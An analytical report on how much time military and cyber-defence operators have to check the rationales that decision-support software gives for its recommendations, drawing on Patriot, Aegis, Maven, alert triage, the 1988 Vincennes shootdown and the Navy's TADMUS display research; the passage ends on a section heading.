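# Decision tempo and the time operators have to check machine rationales

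## Machine recommendations, their reasons and the time to check them

Military forces increasingly use software that proposes an action and leaves a person to agree, refuse or step in. A warship's computer labels an aircraft hostile and proposes firing on it, a targeting program draws a box around a vehicle in drone video, and a security program flags a login on a military network as an intrusion and proposes locking the account. The software's proposal is its *recommendation*. Many systems also display a *rationale*, or explanation, which gives the reasons for the recommendation. It can range from a coloured symbol to several paragraphs from a language model, the kind of software that runs chatbots. A *decision-support system* is software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person.

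A rationale works as a safeguard only if somebody can find the mistake in it. *Scrutiny* means reading the rationale, checking it against something other than the machine's own statement, and being able to act on the result. Without that check, an operator knows the machine's recommendation and its stated reasons, but not whether those reasons are true. *Overreliance* means accepting a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call the underlying tendency automation bias and describe how it can lead people to fail to act because no alarm sounded, or to follow an instruction they should have refused.

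Scrutiny takes time, and the *decision tempo*, the rate at which people must make decisions, may not leave enough of it. The enemy can set the tempo, as when missiles are in the air, but so can the machine or the organisation that runs it. *Machine speed*, a common phrase in writing on military AI, here means a tempo that gives the operator less time than a person needs to scrutinise a single action.

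### From sensor to effect

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, illustrates the steps in a machine recommendation. The radar detects an object and the computer follows it as a "track". The software then assigns the track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

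Patriot operators see each aircraft marked in green for friendly, amber for unknown or red for hostile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course. The colour is a recommendation with almost no rationale attached. For more information, the crew have to query the aircraft themselves, call up its flight history on the console, or ask an AWACS radar plane. The officer in charge then decides whether to engage. The remaining steps are choosing a launcher, loading the target's data into the missile and launching it.

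Targeting differs in that the target is usually not an incoming threat. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known targeting software. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models find and label possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. The user selects a box, sees which aircraft or weapons are near enough to strike the target, and compares the options by constraints such as time to strike. CSIS also cites reporting that US Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, more than a user who doubted a yellow box could realistically check.

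In cyber defence, the recommendation is usually an alert. Detection software monitors a network and flags activity that looks like an attack, and analysts in a security operations centre decide which alerts deserve a closer look, which they call triage. The resulting action might be to disconnect a computer or lock an account. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Those figures describe security centres in general, including civilian ones.

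### Approval mode and veto mode

A great deal depends on what the machine does if the operator doesn't respond. In *approval mode* it waits for the operator to agree, while in *veto mode* it acts unless the operator stops it in time. Both are steps on a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and is reproduced in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999). At level five the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves; at level six the supervisor has "a restricted time to veto" before it goes ahead. Bertuccelli's slides call these modes management by consent and management by exception.

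Kahn and colleagues describe how Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system, can each run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies and ranks threats, but a person must engage them. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets set parameters, though a person can halt the engagement. Aegis has equivalent modes under other names.

If time runs out while an operator is still reading the rationale, the operator has in effect refused the recommendation in approval mode and accepted it in veto mode. Which default is safer depends on what the red symbol represents, which the operator was still trying to find out. If it is a ballistic missile, refusing by default may lead to many deaths on the ground. If it is an airliner or an allied jet, accepting by default kills the people on board.

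Newer designs built on language models tend to promise approval mode. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. It also requires a justification that the decision-maker can trace back to the data sources and accept or reject on their own judgement. This is a good requirement, but the approval step only guarantees that someone presses a button, not that they have time to trace the justification to its sources.

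Veto mode has its own problem, deciding when and how far to intervene, which Dekker and Woods studied in civil air traffic control. They showed four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot a mock-up of a future radar display. In the scenario, aircraft picked their own routes and controllers stepped in only for exceptions. One aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting at a point where two streams of traffic crossed, just after it had reported starting a climb. The group asked how high it was, where it would go, whom they could call, and how many of the other aircraft they should take over. One controller ended by asking whether they had to do anything at all, and the group reached no consensus on when, how broadly or how deeply to intervene.

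This was a single exercise with six people and no hard time limit, so it cannot show how often such paralysis happens in practice. The logic of the dilemma doesn't depend on the sample, though. Whoever holds a veto needs evidence to justify using it, and as Dekker and Woods write, "every second spent assessing a situation will have been lost resolving it".

### The time budget

*Available time* runs from the moment a recommendation appears to the last moment at which the operator can still change the outcome. It is whatever remains after everything else in the chain has taken its share:

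> available time = time until the last useful moment − detection − processing − communication − execution

Against this stands what the person needs:

> time required = reading + checking + deciding

Operators can check a machine's reasons when the check takes no longer than the time available. The "last useful moment" is the point after which the action achieves nothing, such as the moment a missile lands.

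Bertuccelli's slides give enough rough numbers to estimate the time a crew had in Iraq in 2003. The Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi ballistic missile, flew for three to four minutes. Of the shorter time, 180 seconds, detection takes about 20, and selecting a launcher and loading the interceptor takes another 20. The slides don't give the interceptor's flight time, but if it is 30 seconds, the crew has 110 seconds left. Bertuccelli allows 10 to 60 seconds for the officer, with an assistant's help, to confirm the launch, the predicted point of impact and the identity of the object.

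The crew has ample time to check one missile. Checking two at once, at 60 seconds each, would take 120 seconds, which is too long unless the crew can split the work or check faster. The longer-range Al Hussein took six to seven minutes to arrive, and the same calculation gives 290 seconds, enough for four such checks. These estimates come from a student's course slides and are not reliable to the nearest ten seconds. They are broadly consistent with the Army's 2002 guidance, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, which described the time for engagement decisions on such missiles as "very limited".

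In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) reports that Patriot operators in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution. That is the low end of Bertuccelli's range for checking a single object, and the operators also had to make their decision in that time.

Operators can also add time to the budget by starting to check earlier. If an alarm goes off only when a value crosses a threshold, the operator starts checking only then. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having with the situation, and why, so that the supervisor can begin asking questions before any alarm. Part of the checking would then happen before the recommendation appears.

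### Deadlines set by a threat and deadlines set by an organisation

When a missile is in flight, the defenders have a deadline they cannot move. An *imposed deadline*, by contrast, comes from an organisation's own choice of pace or volume. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the operator took twice as long. The deadline comes from the threat if the missile would land, and from the organisation if a queue would get longer or a daily total would be lower.

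The time analysts have for each security alert depends on how many alerts the detectors raise and how many people the organisation employs, not on a deadline chosen by an attacker. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that receive thousands of alerts a day and have a "service window" of one to five minutes for each. A thousand alerts at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Five analysts on eight-hour shifts have 40 hours in total, or 2.4 minutes per alert if they do nothing else all day. At ten thousand alerts, the low end of what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes, they have 14 seconds per alert. Press reports from Gaza describe reviews of about twenty seconds per target, and that limit also looks like a result of volume and staffing.

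Many cases are mixed. An intruder in a network may be copying files while the analyst reads, and a vehicle in a yellow box may drive off. Even in the Patriot example, the deadline was partly imposed, since the army decided how many crews would share the incoming missiles. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Against a missile, more time for checking has to come from earlier detection, quicker execution or more crews. When the deadline is imposed, a commander can also ask for fewer recommendations and accept the loss in output.

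### How many words fit

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, lower than the 300 that textbooks often give. At that rate, a person reads about 20 words in five seconds, 40 in ten and 79 in twenty. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, or 58 to 100 words in twenty seconds. Older adults read more slowly, as do people reading English as a second language, who include many officers in any allied headquarters.

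Training is unlikely to increase reading speed much. Rates above 1,000 words a minute come with a severe loss of understanding, and Brysbaert finds no evidence that readers have several "gears" to choose from; they can either read a text or scan it for particular words.

Some of the older tests in his review are closer to the operator's task than ordinary reading is, because they asked students to mark a word that did not belong in the paragraph. With very easy text and obvious misfits, students read about 309 words a minute. The Minnesota test used college-level paragraphs, and critics complained that its misfits were too hard to notice in normal reading. Students there read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, a person can read about 43 words in twenty seconds. All of these people were reading in quiet rooms, not under fire.

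*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, includes an example of a machine rationale that is one sentence long. In the paper's simulation, ten interceptors protected three sites against ten incoming targets, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, assigned each interceptor a target. The model's sample answer is a row of ten numbers, one target for each interceptor, and a sentence explaining that it reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 "to reduce time-to-asset for the highest-priority threat", with as few switches as possible.

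The original sentence has 14 words, which take three and a half seconds to read. A rationale in words can hardly be shorter, and it is already too long for the job if a person is supposed to approve each answer. Autenrieb and Ostermann note that assignment loops of this sort typically update once every one to two seconds. An operator would still be reading the first sentence when the next one arrived. (Their simulation has no such operator. The software applies each valid answer directly.)

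An air-defence rationale in full sentences would be longer. The following one is invented, but any current language model could write it:

> Assessment: track 4107 hostile, confidence 87%. The aircraft took off from a military airfield at 14:02 and has not answered two IFF queries. It is flying outside the civil air corridor, at 420 knots, and descending through 9,000 feet. Its radar emissions match an attack aircraft based at that airfield. No scheduled civil flight fits its position. On its present course it will pass within three miles of the ship. Recommendation: engage within 90 seconds.

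This is 75 words long. The average reader needs 19 seconds to read it, a reader at 175 words a minute needs 26, and a reader at 130 words a minute, the speed of the later Minnesota students, needs 35. Counting reading time alone, it fits easily within the 90 seconds.

### Why reading is the cheap part

After those 19 seconds, the operator knows the machine's reasons but has not confirmed any of them. The paragraph makes eight claims about the aircraft: the take-off, the unanswered queries, the position outside the corridor, the speed, the descent, the emissions, the absence of a scheduled flight, and the course. The operator has to check each one against another source. The take-off is in the flight history, and scheduled flights are in a timetable. Checking the unanswered queries means sending another query and perhaps having someone test the IFF equipment. The operator has to ask whoever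 runs the electronic sensors about the emissions.

If each check takes ten seconds, which is optimistic, eight checks take 80 seconds. The reading brings the total to 99 seconds, which exceeds the 90 available for the recommendation even before the operator starts deciding.

A claim that looks trivial can be slow to check. The word "descending" takes a quarter of a second to read. But aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing. Cummings recounts that to find out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, the crew had to compare readings from different times and do the subtraction in their heads, on a scratch pad or on a calculator.

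A sensible operator would not check all eight. Seven confirmations still leave room for a mistake, but one solid contradiction, such as an airliner due on that route at that minute, is reason enough to hold fire. The invented paragraph doesn't help the operator choose which one or two claims to test, because it lists the decisive reasons and the weak ones in the same tone.

The 14-word sample sentence from Autenrieb and Ostermann would lead a reader to believe that interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets. But the row of ten numbers above it is identical to the previous assignment in the paper's example prompt, so if the two belong together, no interceptor changed target. They may not belong together, because both are illustrations and perhaps never formed one query and answer. Even so, an operator seeing that screen would have to compare two rows of ten numbers to notice any discrepancy.

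The stated aim is also odd, because swapping interceptors does not change time-to-asset, which the prompt defines as the time until a target reaches the site it is attacking. A defender would hardly want to reduce that time. The intended meaning was presumably time to interception. To judge whether a swap was worthwhile, the operator would need the distances and closing speeds of two interceptors against ten targets, which is 40 numbers. The software checks only whether the first line is a well-formed and permissible row of target numbers, and does not check the sentence.

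The model needs one to two seconds for each query, so an operator can easily take longer to check a rationale than the model took to produce it. Errors are also hard to detect from the wording, because a false claim reads as smoothly as a true one. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) cites evidence from aerial monitoring that such models can be confidently wrong and can interpret an image in ways that the image does not support.

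Cyber defence has the same imbalance, with logs in place of radar tracks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a benchmark for automated triage in which each system receives one alert and must then search a live database of security logs for supporting evidence. A human analyst checking an alert must do the same search, because even a well-written alert does not contain that evidence.

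### Forms of rationale and what they cost

Designers can cut reading time by choosing a shorter form of rationale. The times in the table are based on the average reading speed of 238 words a minute and, for the bullets and the full chain, an assumed sentence length of 15 words.

| Form of rationale | Time to read | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured symbol | A glance | Nothing beyond the classification itself |
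| Confidence number | A glance | Nothing about this case |
| Highlighted input | A glance, plus a look at the marked part | The marked evidence, where it stands |
| One line (14 words) | 3.5 seconds | One or two claims |
| Three to five bullets (45–75 words) | 11–19 seconds | Three to five claims |
| Paragraph (75 words, as above) | 19 seconds | Eight claims |
| Full chain of 10–15 steps (150–225 words) | 38–57 seconds | Ten claims or more |

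Unlike the other items in this list, a confidence number such as "87%" is informative only to someone who knows how often the machine has been right when it showed 87% before, in similar conditions. Operators can learn this in training, but they can't work it out during an engagement.

Only highlighting shortens the checking as well as the reading, because it puts the evidence and the claim in the same place. A Maven user who sees a yellow box around a truck can check the claim by looking at the truck. This works only if the image shows what the user needs to check. It may not show who is driving or whether there are children in the back, and then the user has to open other sources.

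Among recent papers, Zhao and colleagues make the most developed attempt to shorten text rationales. They reject the bare label because it leaves an analyst nothing to verify. They also reject the full chain of reasoning because a model takes too long to write it out. They want an answer within two to three seconds per alert, and existing language models take three to five seconds. So they have a model write 10 to 15 steps for each training example, then keep only the three to five most useful as single-sentence bullets. They train their own models to write in that style from the start.

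A relevance score measures each step's usefulness by how much small changes to the step affect the probability the model assigns to the label. Dividing this score by the step's length gives its "information density". An algorithm then picks the densest steps one at a time until it reaches the word budget, and checks that the shorter chain still supports the label about as well as the full one.

Zhao and colleagues report 94.2% accuracy in grading risk, higher than with the full chains. The method helps less than this figure suggests when an analyst has to catch the remaining errors (58 in every thousand alerts). The score identifies the steps that matter most to the model's own answer, but it does not measure whether a step is true or whether a person could verify it quickly. The two-to-three-second limit also covers only the machine's processing time. Cutting 15 sentences to four saves the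 analyst about 40 seconds of reading per alert, which is useful when the window is one to five minutes, but opening the logs to test one of the four takes as long as before.

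## Attention under stress: USS Vincennes and the displays built after it

A time budget assumes that operators spend the available time on the decision in front of them. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the officers of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. They had several minutes to look at the aircraft, and their computer was measuring its altitude correctly, but they believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing.

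The Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, as did the USS Gettysburg when it shot down an American jet in 2024. Aegis records its own data, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. Two of his superiors, General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments to the report. They disagreed about how much the aircraft's altitude mattered, although they had the same evidence.

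### From take-off to impact

At 06:43 GMT the cruiser Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, after one group of boats had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. The ships were still fighting at about 06:47, when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser's radar picked up the flight over the runway, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 feet.

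An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", the standard label for aircraft coming out of Iran. According to *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the US Navy's history command (Cox, 2018), another operator looked for it in the airline timetable but found no match. Cox blames the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's 27-minute delay in departure. At 06:48 the track's number also changed. The Vincennes had called it 4474, but the frigate USS Sides was reporting the same aircraft as 4131, and the shared system kept 4131.

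Radio warnings began at 06:49, when the aircraft was 40 miles away. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, three on the civil one and none on the air traffic control frequencies. The pilot never answered. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres.

At about 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a military IFF reply. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship had intelligence that Iran's F-14s used the Mode II code 1100. The supervisor saw that code on his indicator and reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen.

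The reply had probably come from a different aircraft. The indicator accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which the operator had to adjust to follow a moving aircraft. The supervisor had left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and atmospheric conditions that day could carry a signal from a military aircraft parked there to the ship. Aegis recorded only the civil code 6760 for Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the commanders, remembered querying the aircraft again and getting only a Mode III reply. The label stayed because Iranian military aircraft were known to use both modes.

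At 06:51 the captain's air-warfare adviser told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles. Headquarters agreed but wanted the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge.

The aircraft was 20 miles from the ship at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire. At 16 miles it was at 11,230 feet. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the aircraft at 06:54:43, eight miles away and at 13,500 feet.

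### How long the captain had

Accounts of the shootdown give the time as either 3 minutes 45 seconds or about seven minutes. Both figures come from the investigation but measure different intervals.

| Interval | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 7 min 8 s | First radar detection | Missile impact (Fogarty's timeline) |
| 7 min 5 s | First radar detection | Decision to fire (Crist) |
| About 3 min 45 s | About 06:50, when the F-14 report went round | Decision to fire |
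| About 3 min 40 s | Rogers first hears of a possible threat | Decision to fire |
| Less than 1 min | Aircraft nears the ten-mile mark | Decision to fire (Crist) |
| 20–30 s | First report of descent | Decision to fire (Crowe) |

The two seven-minute figures cannot both be right, because Rogers turned the key 38 seconds before impact. Press reports also caused some of the confusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* counted the 3 minutes 45 seconds from take-off, which would put the shootdown about three minutes too early.

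The relevant interval for a captain checking a label is the 3 minutes 40 seconds. The Vincennes's captain had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away, which at its speed added about 80 seconds to that interval.

### A climbing aircraft and a reported descent

The tapes record an unbroken climb. Several operators remembered something else, as these four examples from Fogarty's timeline show:

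| Point in the flight | Recorded by Aegis | Remembered by an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| During the engagement | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The display made altitude hard to follow. The captain and his adviser sat before four large screens that showed symbols for every track but could not show live altitude. They had to read altitude as a number on a smaller screen at their own consoles. As Cummings noted, the crew had to work out the trend by comparing readings. Near the end the Airbus was gaining about 300 feet every ten seconds, so an officer would have had to remember, say, 11,200 and notice that it had become 11,500. The large screen also drew the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers counted the aircraft's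 distance from the centreline against it, although it was a little over three miles off and well inside the airway.

Rogers focused on the gunboats, which he thought were the more immediate threat, and kept his screen and cursor on them. One of his two guns had jammed with a round in the barrel, and the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks. He relied on his adviser for the aircraft, and trusted him more than anyone else aboard in air defence. The adviser had an altitude reading on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

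The officers on the Vincennes believed their colleagues over the machine's own measurement, which was right, so nobody aboard over-relied on a machine's recommendation in the usual sense. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types. A person had supplied the label "F-14", but on the large screen it looked like any other system data. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's information.

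How little the crew could take in is clearest at the console of the air-warfare coordinator, who had to authorise the missile. Rogers had moved his most experienced air-defence officer to the adviser's seat, and the man now at this console had qualified only through on-the-job training. Shortly before the launch, his console displayed a two-word message, "SELECT WEAPON". He pressed "ENGAGE" or "ASSIGN" five times, and the message came back each time. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Meanwhile, another operator who needed his authorisation had pressed the same request button more than 20 times.

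### What the Sides concluded

The USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and its captain, David Carlson, watched the same aircraft with a less advanced radar. He noted it at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The US Department of Defense record lists his reasons as the distance at which it would pass his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. These reasons would all apply to an F-14 too, so the record doesn't establish that he had recognised an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson had recognised it as one but kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

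Two of his crew came closer to the truth. They remembered identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrimage flight and telling the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for the captain. The officer didn't remember hearing this.

The two ships differed in both workload and risk, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of workload. The Sides was not in a gun battle, and its crew read the altitude correctly. But the aircraft was also not flying towards the Sides, so Carlson risked much less by being wrong.

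### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment," meaning that the information coordinator had accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. He was the main source of the descent reports. He had called out updates whenever the circuit was free because he feared his commanders would forget the aircraft, and by the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had all concluded independently that the aircraft was descending.

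Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator swapped range and altitude on his read-out, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The coordinator's testimony fits this explanation well. He remembered the altitude staying the same between 15 and 11 miles and then falling, with the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate produced by mistaking range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet. Another operator's memory of 7,800 feet came from the airliner's fall. According to Fogarty, the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

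Rogers made the main criticism of the stress explanation, arguing that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded and remembered altitudes and speeds statistically and supported him. Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than the crew's failure to tell the two aircraft apart, and that they lacked feedback that would have corrected the error. Cox gives the same account. After Flight 655 became track 4131, the system reassigned its old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots.

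Fogarty's own timeline partly supports the two-aircraft theory. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Members of the crew remembered a speed of 445 to 450 knots, and Flight 655 never flew that fast. But the number dropped out of the system 40 seconds later, by 06:53:40 at the latest, which was before the first wrong altitude report. Crowe dates that report after 06:53:45. Fogarty also found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, although this doesn't rule out that somebody asked about the old number. The theory explains the remembered speed well but the final altitude reports poorly, and both errors may have happened.

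On either theory, the correct altitude was in the system under the correct track number. It is less certain that this altitude would have changed the outcome. Crowe thought it would not have, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and an unidentified one would have counted as a possible threat anyway. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist has the better case, since Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

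Cox also reports that other naval officers criticized Rogers, saying he had created his own emergency. He had taken the ship off its assigned station and into Iranian waters to pursue the boats. If they were right, Rogers was partly responsible for the shortage of attention. The aircraft's approach limited the time he had to decide, but he had chosen the battle that occupied him during that time.

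### What a written rationale would have added

Suppose the Vincennes had carried software that could write the following (invented) note:

> Track 4131 has climbed steadily since take-off and is now at 11,000 feet. It has sent a civil transponder code throughout. A military code was received once, from the airfield's distance rather than the aircraft's.

An average reader takes seven seconds to read these 27 words, and Rogers had 220 seconds. He could have checked the first claim by having someone read out the altitude twice. Judged on time alone, the note is easily short enough.

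Perhaps nobody would have read a three-sentence rationale on a side screen, since it would have competed for attention with the gunboats, the jammed gun and several voices on the headset. The adviser did not look at a correct number in front of him, and the coordinator repeatedly misread a two-word instruction.

The software might also have justified the mistaken label "F-14" with many true statements: the aircraft had left an airfield used by fighters, was heading for the ship, had answered none of the warnings, matched no scheduled departure and had been linked to a military code. An operator who checked these against the ship's records would have found them all correct. But a rationale written only to support the label could have omitted that the aircraft was climbing, which the operator needed to know.

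The investigators asked for display changes more modest than adding written reasons. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen. Crowe also wanted that screen to show the words "ascending" or "descending", and some way to separate crucial information from the rest, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays.

### TADMUS and how officers decide

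The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), funded by the Office of Naval Research. It covered both training and displays, and *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) set out plans for a last phase that would combine the two. The display work is the part that bears on rationales.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, based the prototype on *recognition-primed decision making*, a theory associated with the psychologist Gary Klein. It holds that experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type, and the usual response comes to mind with it. An officer who sees a fast, closing, silent aircraft thinks "attack" and starts the drill of warning, illuminating and firing, without listing options.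 This is quick, but a single wrong feature can make a situation look like the wrong type, as one stray IFF code did on the Vincennes.

*Explanation-based reasoning* is slower. The officer, not a machine, builds a story that accounts for the evidence, including what is missing, and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. For example, an airliner whose pilot isn't listening to the distress frequency would explain both the silence and the climb.

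An earlier analysis, which Morrison and colleagues cite, found that when ship commanders assessed a situation, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching features to past experience and 12% involved building a story. When they chose an action, they recognised an applicable tactic 94% of the time. A display that lays out arguments therefore supports the less common kind of thinking, though an officer may still need that kind when the familiar pattern is wrong.

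The programme also tested experienced officers on existing equipment in a simulator, and they made errors much like those made aboard the Vincennes. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, attached past events to the wrong track, and kept their first threat assessment whatever information arrived later. So both Fogarty's account and Rogers's describe mistakes that competent officers make even in a simulator, without real gunboats to fight.

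### The prototype's display modules

Morrison and colleagues decided that the prototype should organise data without filtering them heavily or making the decision. It replaced numbers with pictures where it could. Most of its modules supported recognition:

- The track profile drew an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its past path whenever the officer selected it. It also drew the reach of both sides' weapons. Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line.
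- The track summary gave speed, course, IFF and intelligence in one place, with an arrow for rising, level or falling altitude.
- The response manager laid out the planned actions for a type of target along a scale of distance and marked those already taken.
- A row of buttons along the bottom showed the highest-priority tracks and lit up when one had a new alert. If an officer had fixed on one problem, the movement of the buttons was meant to draw attention to another.

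A map with colour-coded symbols and optional air corridors completed the later version of the display.

The *basis for assessment* module came closest to a written rationale. It displayed the data behind the prototype's own threat assessment of each track. The officer picked a hypothesis (potential threat, non-threat or unknown) and saw separate lists of supporting evidence, counter-evidence, and the assumptions the hypothesis required. Morrison and colleagues hoped the module would prevent attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft by making conflicting data stand out.

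For Flight 655 under the hypothesis "threat", it might have looked like this (an invented example):

Several facts suggested that the aircraft was hostile: it had taken off from a military airfield, it was closing on the ship, it did not reply to warnings, and a military IFF code was received once. Other facts suggested that it was not: it was climbing inside a civil airway, it sent a civil IFF code throughout, and it had no radar emissions. Judging it hostile also meant assuming that it carried an anti-ship weapon, had heard the warnings, and had sent the military code itself.

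This rationale is 48 words long and takes about 12 seconds to read. It is better than a paragraph that argues for one conclusion because the second list includes the climb even if nobody thinks to ask about it. An officer can also use the third list to decide what to check. An officer who doubts that the pilot has heard the warnings can try an air traffic control frequency, and one who doubts the source of the military code can reset the indicator and query again. But software would have listed the assumption about the code's source only if its designers had foreseen that kind of error, and the officer would first have had to select the track and open the lists.

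### The evaluation

Eight expert Navy teams tested an early version in a simulated combat information centre. The study focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios presented many tracks in a short time, and a good number were ambiguous. Beforehand, all teams trained on both set-ups and played two practice scenarios.

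The researchers recorded tactical actions, use of the displays, control inputs and voice communications, and then questioned the officers. Teams using the prototype needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were significant. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the officers had a better grasp of the situation with the prototype.

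This is good evidence that the package helped, because the teams were experts and the same teams worked under both conditions. It is weaker evidence about rationales, because the teams had either the whole prototype or none of it, and Morrison and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to assess each module's contribution objectively. An arrow for altitude may have helped more than the lists of evidence. More defensive action is an improvement when the threat is real, but the Vincennes took defensive action against an airliner. The three main results do not include how often a team fired on an innocent aircraft.

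### Where the officers looked

Observers noted once a minute whether the two officers were attending to the prototype, and the officers were doing so in 66% of these observations. Commanding officers used it somewhat more than tactical action officers did, particularly to keep track of individual aircraft.

One module compared a track's speed, altitude and other values with those of known threats, and used coloured squares to show how well they matched. It was meant to help officers with pattern matching, which makes up most of what they do. They did not much like it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. A rationale can therefore go unused even when its form suits the theory and the time available.

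Morrison, Marshall and colleagues later measured attention more directly in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (1997). Four commanding officers and three tactical action officers wore head-mounted eye trackers through two scenarios, one with low workload and one with high. In both, they looked at the prototype about 5.5 times a minute, or once every 11 seconds. Under high workload, each look tended to last somewhat longer, and the differences between officers grew. The total share of time they spent looking at the prototype was well below the observers' 66%, and the chart that plots it runs only to 30%. An observer can judge that an officer is "attending" to a display even when the officer is looking elsewhere most of the time.

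Brief glances work better for reading an arrow or a rising line than for reading a list of evidence. To spend 12 seconds reading a list, an officer would need either one unusually long look or several short ones, finding the place again each time.

Neither study establishes which modules officers relied on when they were pressed, or whether the evidence lists changed anyone's mind. Observers could often tell which module an officer was looking at, but not what the officer took from it. The eye-tracking researchers had limited data on single modules and called their results preliminary. They collected some of these data by showing officers still screens and asking set questions, including "Why might you be wrong in your assessment?" This can show where an officer looks for counter-evidence when asked, with no scenario running. To find out what officers do unprompted, Morrison and colleagues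 suggested examining their eye movements around critical events within a scenario.

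## Wrong inputs and trained trust: the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns

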